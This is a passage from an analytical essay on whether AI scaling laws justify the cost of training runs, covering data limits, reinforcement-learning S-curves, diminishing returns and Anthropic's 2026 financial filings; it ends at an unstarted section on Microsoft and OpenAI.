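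This is weaker evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish a chart, the date of the forecast or its error, and Chen was promoting a product. The run was also not a clean test of an extrapolation. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on the discussion, records that the team made changes during training and that some helped more than expected. An engineer also found a rare bug in PyTorch, the software library OpenAI used, that had caused several seemingly unrelated faults. If the final loss did match the forecast, it was partly because people monitored the loss and repaired the run during training.

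The reception was cool, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the model "a nothing burger". Two former employees told the magazine that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. That is hard to reconcile with the naming convention, under which a tenfold increase in compute raised the version number by only 0.5. Either OpenAI had planned a larger increase, or it had hoped that a tenfold one would bring a more noticeable improvement than it did.

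Customers compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o rather than the GPT-4 of 2023. GPT-4o was a smaller model that benefited from later improvements in training. Chen reported that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60 percent of the time for everyday use and almost 70 percent for professional work. But *GPT 4.5* lists prices 15 times as high as GPT-4o's for input and 10 times as high for output.

GPT-4.5 also faced competition from models that work through a problem at length before answering. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* notes that OpenAI's own launch video showed it behind one of these, o3-mini, which was about 50 times cheaper. GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a test of software engineering work, but trailed deep research, an OpenAI system that carries out research in many steps. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives the scores as 32.6 percent for GPT-4.5, 23.3 percent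 for GPT-4o, 10.8 percent for o3-mini and about 48 percent for deep research. Within two months of the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

*GPT 4.5* calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". That is an understandable judgement of the product, but the same notes quote OpenAI staff saying that the loss was predictable. The available evidence suggests that the loss met the curve, though this rests on OpenAI's word, and that buyers did not think the improvement was worth the price.

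### The supply of text

Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters in November 2024 that results from scaling up pretraining, the main training run on general text, had plateaued. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference the next month, he explained that computing power keeps growing but the supply of training text does not, because there is only one internet.

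Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws rest on the assumption that every training token is new, but a laboratory that has used up its text can continue training only by repeating it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how this repetition affects performance. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, some with as many as 1,500 passes (epochs) through the same text.

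Their law replaces the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, D′, the amount of fresh text that would have been worth as much:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The 15 is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. They discount surplus parameters in a similar way. For a laboratory with 10 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives:

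| Passes through the text | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 |
| 16 | 160 | 105 |
| 64 | 640 | 158 |
| No limit | No limit | 160 |

Training on repeated text works nearly as well as training on new text for up to about four passes. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their largest model for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than with a single pass over 178 billion. They call differences of this size negligible, though on a curve as flat as GPT-3's, a 0.5 percent difference in loss corresponds to about a tenth of the compute. Training the same model for 64 passes instead of 16 takes four times the compute but increases the effective amount of text by only half, and further passes add almost nothing.

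The data shortage also changes how to divide a compute budget. Muennighoff and colleagues found that as compute grows, the number of passes over the data should grow slightly faster than the number of parameters. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations, a model 27 percent smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommended reached a lower loss than one of the recommended size.

Newer measurements show less benefit from heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text, instead of estimating the value of a repeat from a fitted formula. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, which agrees well with the earlier study. But with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token had lost half its value after roughly five passes, compared with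 about 25 under the 2023 formula.

Chai and Xiong also found that too much repetition does harm. Under the 2023 formula, returns shrink to zero, so extra compute is wasted but never makes the model worse. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare, the model ended with a higher loss than one pass over the same text would have given. For 500 million unique tokens, their fit predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. It predicts a higher loss for any larger compute budget, however that budget is divided between model size and passes.

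For an investor, this curve is different because it turns upwards at a finite amount of compute. It is unclear how far the result applies to frontier models. The main grid of runs stopped at 361 million parameters and used a single training recipe, and other researchers have found that regularization (methods that discourage memorisation) lowers the loss achievable with a fixed body of text. How a laboratory repeats its text also matters. Chai and Xiong got a much higher loss, by up to 0.46 bits per byte, when they replayed each portion of the text several times in a row instead of spreading the repeats out.

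How soon these limits take effect depends on how much text there is. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of public text (range: 100 trillion to a quadrillion) and that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. Parekh also cites an estimate that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took nearly 10^27 operations.

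By a rough calculation, one pass over 300 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, nearly 30 times Astra's compute. At 200 tokens per parameter, closer to what developers choose when they want a model that is cheap to run, it would take only about three times Astra's compute. So laboratories that overtrain are near the limit, while those that follow Chinchilla are further from it. Both estimates assume that all public text is worth training on, but much of it is not.

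OpenAI's staff said they had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but with GPT-4.5 they were "much more data bound" for some kinds of data. One of them expected research to move towards learning more from each token, with gains of "10% here, 20% there" adding up over time.

Developers can also add code to the training text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python could double the effective amount of data, even for models tested only on ordinary language. Another option is synthetic data, which is training text written by models, but Platformer wrote in 2024 that this had yet to produce a breakthrough. According to Parekh, Epoch AI considers synthetic data a possible way past the limit, with reliable gains mostly in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. A program can check whether the text is right in those areas, whereas a model that trains on its own unchecked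 guesses has no obvious way to learn which were wrong. New web pages are also no longer a dependable source of human writing. Parekh cites a study in which more than half of new English-language web articles in late 2024 were AI-written.

The heads of the large laboratories denied that there was a plateau. "There is no wall," Altman posted the same week. Amodei said he had seen the same doubts often enough to expect scaling to continue, but admitted that "nothing but inductive inference" supported this. Platformer points out that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. Neither man offered a measurement or answered the point about data, and Sutskever had published no measurement either.

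### Two new curves

By then OpenAI had another way to use compute. In September 2024 it introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and each update makes the successful ones more likely. Alongside o1, OpenAI published two charts of its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used while answering. On both, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line when compute was plotted on a logarithmic scale.

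The charts resembled the old scaling curve, but the vertical axis showed correct answers instead of loss. Readers therefore did not have to make the difficult conversion from loss to ability, at least for this competition. A line that adds the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot pass 100 percent. OpenAI put no amounts on the compute axes, so nobody outside the company could work out what the next few points would cost.

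Repeated sampling is the simplest illustration of why extra compute helps when a model answers a question. If a model solves a problem on 1 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 10 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 100. *Scaling Laws* describes experiments in which the share of problems solved at least once rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. The method is useful only if a person or program can identify the right answer.

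Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. A poker program can search through what might happen next, so the result is weak evidence of how far thinking time can replace larger models and longer training on general questions.

Spending on the computation a model uses to answer questions also carries a different risk from spending on training. A laboratory pays for a training run before the model has any customers, but it pays for this computation as each question comes in and can charge the customer for it.

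### ScaleRL

For a year after o1, no public study had done for reinforcement learning what Kaplan and colleagues did for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in a project led from Meta, attempted this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 updates, with 16 attempts at each problem.

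They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. They chose this shape because power-law fits to the same data were less stable. They also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, when progress was irregular.

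The main result is ScaleRL, a recipe that combines existing methods and follows the fitted curve closely. In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. In another, with a larger mixture-of-experts model, they extended a fit from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. In both tests, the later measurements lay close to the predicted curve. The researchers report no numerical error for these forecasts. Their margin of ±0.02 measures how much the fitted ceiling varies between runs, which they estimated by repeating a smaller run three times.

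These extrapolations cover factors of 2 and 2.8 in compute, compared with at least 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. They also start from data in the same run, after it had used a third to a half of its compute. Such a forecast would not help a laboratory plan a run a hundred times larger, and the formula applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems.

The distance matters because an S-curve can look straight for a long way. Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 20 percent, has a ceiling of 60 percent and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. A researcher who has measured it at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours could equally well draw a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

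| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 80,000 | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| 160,000 | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The two forecasts differ by just over one percentage point at twice the measured compute, and by nine points at eight times. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the same two shapes on real runs and finds that both fit very well. Its forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning, where training was noisier. It also reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford, so most of them would be working with data that doesn't yet show the ceiling.

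### What a ceiling does to the investment case

A pretraining curve also has a limit, the irreducible loss, but a model approaches it more slowly than it approaches the ceiling of the S-curve above. In Liu's theory, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, so a developer who can afford another factor of ten can still make substantial progress. On the S-curve, once the model is well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute roughly halves the remaining gap to the ceiling. Ten times the compute removes about 90 percent of that gap, leaving little for further investment to gain.

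A laboratory can justify a larger training run by extrapolating a power law, but if performance follows an S-curve, it has to know where on the curve it is. More compute may be an excellent purchase below the midpoint, but near the top it is a bad one at almost any price, and the money should go into raising the curve's ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one of their set-ups with a small change, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Without it, according to their formula, no amount of compute would have brought the model to 0.53. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, though both slowed progress at first. The most visible gain came from a larger starting model. The mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller model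 had used. This gives a second justification for investing in pretraining, since a better base model makes the later training more productive.

Small trials can mislead in reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that were ahead at small scale had lower ceilings and fell behind later, so a laboratory that picked the winner of a short test could put its whole budget into the wrong method. This is usually not a problem in pretraining, where Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs lower the error at every scale. The ceiling also depends on the problems used. A model that has stopped improving on one set may still have much to learn from a harder one, so a plateau on competition mathematics does not show that reinforcement learning in general has stopped producing gains.

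OpenAI's spending followed the new curves for a time. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training offered better returns for each extra dollar. OpenAI could not quickly have scaled post-training up to GPT-4.5's level, and post-training such a large base model would have taken too much time and too many experiments. Investment could therefore shift away from pretraining even if pretraining's scaling curve held.

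### Pretraining in 2026

OpenAI returned to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6 Astra. At a briefing reported by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called it the company's largest training run. OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to 吕 (2026) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Clark said that, on the tests OpenAI watches during pretraining, Astra improved more over the previous model, Sol, than Sol had over its predecessor.

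Clark's comparison is more informative than Astra's scores on public tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the finished model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so high scores in mathematics or programming cannot show which of these was responsible for them. But Clark gave no figures, and a jump larger than the last one may still differ from the predicted size.

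Figures came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal loss measurements. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use this measure to compare their models and to agree on safety standards, and accepts that publishing it helps OpenAI's competitors. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the cross-entropy loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, to which the last column adds the equivalent probability on the correct token:

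| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

These losses were measured on base models, before reinforcement learning, and Pachocki notes that reasoning at length does not lower them, so the fall must come from pretraining. This is good evidence against a plateau, and Raschka (2026) interprets it that way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

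OpenAI plotted the losses against dates instead of compute, so the plot doesn't show whether they followed the old curve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. No scaling law predicts a sudden change of pace at a particular date, so something else must have changed.

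More compute alone is unlikely to explain the acceleration. On a power law with GPT-3's exponent, a fall of 0.156 from a loss of 0.80 would take about 90 times the compute, every year. Part of the acceleration may be OpenAI catching up, because its releases in the two years after GPT-4 were smaller models, which would have kept the line nearly flat while its methods and hardware improved. Pachocki's post points to better methods, since it suggests that another "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could arrive as soon as 2027.

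Over the longer period, the improvement looks closer to GPT-3's trend. Reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 43 times the compute at GPT-3's exponent, and the compute estimates for GPT-4 and Astra differ by a factor of roughly 40. The match is suggestive at most, because the 0.76 may belong to another model, the exponent comes from web text instead of code, and the calculation ignores the irreducible loss. If OpenAI's methods also became more efficient, as everyone involved believes, then the loss fell more slowly per unit of effective compute than it would have on GPT-3's curve.

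Raschka asks for a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would settle this, and investors should want it too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If they also account for a very large part of the fall in losses, then much of the improvement in 2026 came from moving to a lower curve rather than further along the old one, and a competitor who bought the same number of chips but lacked the same methods would not get that improvement.

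## Whether the gains are worth the money

The last step of the investment argument is deciding whether a model's abilities will earn back the cost of the training run. A laboratory still faces this decision when it has a good forecast of its next model's loss and a fair idea of what the model will be able to do. The scaling curve does not measure income, but it does show that each improvement costs more than the one before. People who accept the same curve have drawn opposite conclusions from this.

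### Diminishing returns

On OpenAI's 2020 curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. A laboratory that starts from a run costing $10 million pays another $90 million for the first 11 percent reduction, $900 million for the second, and $9 billion for the third.

The philosopher Toby Ord stresses this arithmetic in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of text as the 11th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem with such exponents tractable. Ord also objects to how OpenAI drew its graphs. Both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner, which would make any power law look equally steep. Ord calls the overall pattern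 "poor but predictable scaling". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the loss a second time would take another factor of a million in compute, and that after that "probably it's game over".

The formula that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla gives a different impression. When a laboratory divides its compute in the best way, the formula reduces to

L(C) = E + KC^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α + β)

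as Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out. E is the irreducible loss and K is a constant. DeepMind's own constants make κ about 0.155, and the corrected ones make it about 0.178, so ten times the compute removes 30 to 34 percent of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times the compute instead of a million.

The corrected formula shows how much the choice of measure matters. This is what it gives for a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute:

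| Measure | Chinchilla's compute | Ten times as much | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1.974 nats | 1.921 nats | 2.7 percent lower |
| Reducible loss | 0.157 nats | 0.104 nats | 34 percent lower |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 13.9% | 14.6% | 5 percent higher |
| Typical probability of a whole 100-token passage | – | – | Nearly 200 times as high |

Ord points out that the Chinchilla curve bends on logarithmic axes, and concludes that the bend makes scaling look even worse. This is correct for the total loss, because with a floor of 1.817 nats, no amount of compute could lower Chinchilla's loss by more than 8 percent. But the floor comes from the part of text that no model could predict, and customers lose nothing when a model fails to predict it.

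None of these percentages measures usefulness. Parekh cites New York Times figures showing that the compute used to train OpenAI's models grew about fifty million times between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Under the 2020 law, that would lower the loss by 59 percent, or slightly more than half. In the same eight years, the models went from a research project to something businesses pay for. Halving the loss can therefore be worth a great deal, but investors can't infer from this what the next halving will be worth.

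The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns to scale have always diminished, so a report of diminishing returns is news only if it means that results have fallen below the known power law.

### The investment condition

A laboratory should compare a large run with the best alternative, which is often a smaller run. The large run is worth the extra money if

Σ E[ΔV_t] / (1 + r)^t > ΔK

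ΔV_t is the extra income from the better model in year t, after subtracting the cost of serving customers. E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes, including failure. The discount rate r is the annual return investors could expect from a similarly risky investment, and ΔK is the extra cost of the run.

Suppose a laboratory can train a model for $200 million or one with ten times the compute for $2 billion, so that ΔK is $1.8 billion. With a discount rate of 15 percent, the result depends on what happens in the market:

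| What happens | Extra income | Value today | After the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sells as planned for two years | $1.2 billion in years 1 and 2 | $1.95 billion | Gain of $0.15 billion |
| Customers take a year longer to adopt it | $1.2 billion in years 2 and 3 | $1.70 billion | Loss of $0.10 billion |
| A rival matches it after a year | $1.2 billion in year 1 | $1.04 billion | Loss of $0.76 billion |
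| It opens up a larger market | $3 billion in years 1 and 2 | $4.88 billion | Gain of $3.08 billion |

All four cases have the same compute and the same loss, and the laboratory could have forecast the loss perfectly in each. The scaling curve does not determine how much the model earns or when it earns it.

A reliable curve can still change the decision by reducing technical risk. If the run has a 30 percent chance of failing and bringing in nothing extra, the expected value in the first case is only $1.37 billion, and the laboratory should choose the smaller model. If good forecasting lowers that chance to 5 percent, the expected value rises to $1.85 billion, which just covers the cost.

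### Cheaper compute and the case for waiting

The price of a given amount of training also falls over time. Lu distinguishes the computation that a model's design requires, which belongs in the scaling law, from the time and electricity needed to carry it out. Better chips, less precise arithmetic and better software reduce both without changing the law. Lu argues that scaling can continue at an acceptable cost only if this efficiency keeps doubling.

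Lu's formula gives the effect of efficiency doubling for a developer that has already spent one year's budget on training and spends the same amount each year for ten more years. Without efficiency gains, it accumulates 11 times its original compute, which removes 35 percent of the reducible loss at the corrected exponent of 0.178. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a rate that earlier research found for image recognition, it accumulates nearly 350 times its original compute and removes 65 percent.

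Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that the compute used in large training runs was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these make effective compute grow 12-fold a year. But Ord argues that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the power law, so the next improvement of the same size still needs the same large multiple of compute.

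Falling costs also give a developer a reason to wait. If better algorithms alone cut the cost of a training run to a third each year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $330 million next year. Training today makes sense only if having the model a year earlier is worth the extra $670 million. That can easily be true for a company with impatient customers and close rivals, but deciding whether it is requires a judgement about the market.

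### Rivals and falling prices

Altman's essay *Three Observations* (2025) estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. As evidence, it says the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Altman presents this as good news because lower prices lead to much more use, but they also reduce what the owner of an existing model earns from each use. If the price falls tenfold in a year, customers must use the model ten times as much to keep revenue level, and many of them will have moved to a newer model.

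Anthropic's accounts suggest that models do age this quickly. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus for a public sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Azhar's *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026) reports that models no more than six months old brought in over 80 percent of current revenue. Anthropic therefore has to earn most of its return on a training run soon after it releases the model, which makes a delay in adoption expensive.

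Competition can also make a run worthwhile for each developer but wasteful for all of them together. Suppose two developers each earn $5 billion, and a larger model costs $2 billion and takes $3 billion of business from a rival that does not have one. If only one developer trains the larger model, it ends up with $6 billion and the other with $2 billion. If both do, they keep their customers and end up with $3 billion each. Whatever the other does, each developer is better off training the larger model, although both would have more money if neither trained it. The extra income in the investment condition should therefore include the revenue a company would lose by not training, which can justify a run that brings no new customers to the industry.

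### The option to stop

A developer that pays for one run at a time can learn from each before deciding on the next. Suppose a first run loses $200 million on its own but shows whether a much larger second run would be profitable. The second run has a 30 percent chance of gaining $3 billion and a 70 percent chance of losing $3 billion. A developer that can stop after the first run has an expected gain of 0.3 × $3 billion − $0.2 billion, or $700 million. One that must commit to both in advance has an expected loss of $1.4 billion.

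Stopping is easiest for a developer that rents its computers by the month, and much harder for one that has signed contracts years ahead, as Anthropic has. Such a developer could still use spare chips to serve customers, or perhaps rent them out, but both would bring in less if demand for AI were weak everywhere.

### Whether value grows faster than cost

Branwen made an early case for spending more in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The essay puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, a lot for machine learning but little for a government or a large company. Because the curves were not bending, Branwen proposed scaling up another 100 to 1,000 times and estimated that a 100-fold increase would cost at most a hundredth of the Manhattan Project. Branwen thought models with trillions of parameters looked possible for $10 million to $100 million.

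Branwen admitted that nobody knew what abilities each further drop in loss would bring, but the case for spending did not depend on a forecast of income. A funder could afford to spend $100 million to find out, and the possible benefits were enormous. This was a good argument for the next run or two, and GPT-4's success supports it. It is much weaker for commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars, because a failure on that scale could destroy the company that made them.

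Altman's essay also claims that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Altman argues that the socioeconomic value of these equal gains is "super-exponential", and concludes that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

The conclusion depends on how much each step multiplies the value. If ten times the compute brings ten times the value, value keeps pace with cost. If it brings only four times the value, the larger runs eventually lose money. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself grows. With invented numbers, in billions of dollars:

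| Cost of the run | Value if every step multiplies it by 4 | Value if the multiplier grows (4, 10, 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 100 | 19.2 | 300 |

The two columns are identical for the first two runs, so a company that has made money on both runs cannot tell which column applies to it. The third run loses $5.2 billion in one column and gains $2 billion in the other. Altman says the scaling laws are accurate over many orders of magnitude, but those laws describe a model's prediction error, and his essay gives no data for its claim about value.

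The benefits of AI may also go to people other than its developers. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about transistor companies. A similar spread would be good for the public, but investors' returns depend on how much of the value the developers keep.

Ord calls the scaling poor but does not conclude that the investment is bad. He accepts in *The Scaling Paradox* that income may grow much faster than the technical measures. If it grows faster than cost, one would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they can. Profits from each model could then pay for the next until power, chips or data ran out. Ord also thinks the early believers in scaling saw that costs could rise thousands-fold and a large company could still afford them, while the potential benefits included replacing more than half of human labour. On this view,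 the case for spending rests on the size of the potential benefits, and the curve only indicates how much the attempt will cost.

The Decoder reports that Amodei trusts the scaling laws, but he worries about when the money will arrive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) quotes him describing a "real dilemma" in December 2025. Data centres can take years to set up, and nobody knows how quickly AI's economic value will grow.

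In February 2026 he gave figures for this, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and companies have to reserve data centres one or two years ahead. Starting from $10 billion, two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion, but fivefold growth would bring it to only $250 billion. He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came in at $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He also expected that a technical breakthrough could take years to produce income. A developer could therefore correctly predict what its model will be able to do and still fail because it bought the compute a year too early.

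In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to expect such delays. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on capability. A hospital or a bank that buys a better model may first have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. These delays move income into later years in the investment condition, and a larger training run does little to bring it forward.

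The best financial evidence against a long delay comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, while its computing costs had quadrupled. Revenue can evidently outgrow computing costs for a while. But this is one company over one year, and much of the demand was for help with programming, where customers can quickly test whether an answer works, so the figures are weaker evidence about hospitals and banks.

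### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic was using compute as a selling point by 2023. In investor documents that TechCrunch reported on that April, the company planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and expected it to take about 10^25 operations and $1 billion over 18 months. It also argued that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

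A scaling law can forecast the loss of a model trained with 10^25 operations, but no scaling law defines "ten times as capable". The claim about rivals is a separate argument, and so far it has been wrong. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models did worse against competitors' models, including OpenAI's.

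The 2026 prospectus makes much larger claims. Reuters, as quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026), describes a draft as a bet that AI will transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says AI could cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A loss curve only indirectly supports these arguments about the size of the market and the danger of falling behind.

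In its risk warnings, Anthropic says that it expects its growth to slow over time and that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments, Herrera and Kahn report. By June 2026, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, just over 2 percent of Anthropic's cloud-computing commitments.

### Anthropic's accounts

Parekh gives the main figures from the filing:

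| Period | Revenue | Net loss | Net loss without the revaluation of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | – | – |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $42 billion | $7.7 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $80.7 billion | $8.4 billion |

The 2025 net loss is from the Reuters report that Gruber quotes. Most of the losses come from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the value of what it owed the noteholders rose too, and that increase counts as a loss under accounting rules even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss for the first half of 2026, which excludes these revaluations, was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

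The filing's revenue figures are lower than those Amodei gave in interviews, which were about $100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion for 2025. He was probably quoting annualised rates, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. If revenue grows steadily tenfold during a year, the year's total is 39 percent of the annualised rate at year-end. His 2023 and 2024 figures would then correspond to $39 million and $390 million in revenue for the year, very close to the filing. Comparing an annualised rate with a full year's costs therefore makes a fast-growing company look much more profitable than it is.

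Anthropic's computing costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, on revenue of about $17 billion. The company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Revenue grew 47 percent that quarter, after more than doubling in the previous one. The article also puts Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

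Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on models it has yet to sell. Herrera and Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with the $9.7 billion for research and future models. The $9.7 billion may include the $2.4 billion, because the quarterly results suggest that Anthropic's computing in the first quarter would otherwise have cost more than its entire operations. Either way, the company spent three to four times as much on research and future models as on serving customers.

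Anthropic's existing models earn several times what they cost to run, and whether the company makes a profit depends largely on how much it spends on the next ones. Its accounts are therefore hard to use as a test of whether the training investments are worth the money, because the income in any period comes from earlier training runs while most of the computing cost is for later ones. Suppose each model earns twice what it costs to train, and each costs five times as much as the one before. If the first model costs $1, the company will earn $2 from it while spending $5 on the second. It will report a loss every year that this growth continues, even though every model earns back its cost. When spending stops growing, the company will become very profitable, unless the last and largest model fails to earn back its cost.

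Investors have priced in a lot of further growth. PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40 to 50 percent left after the direct costs of providing the service. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60 percent a year from its third-quarter rate. That is far slower than Anthropic's recent growth, but the company would have to sustain it for about four years in a business where products become outdated within months. Parekh reports that by October some investors were discussing valuations of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, which would require even more revenue.

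Gruber argues that the price makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence, rather than being one strong company among several. PitchBook's figures don't require anything so extreme, but they do require Anthropic to keep good margins while rivals can see from the filing exactly how much room they have to undercut it.

### Microsoft's return on OpenAI

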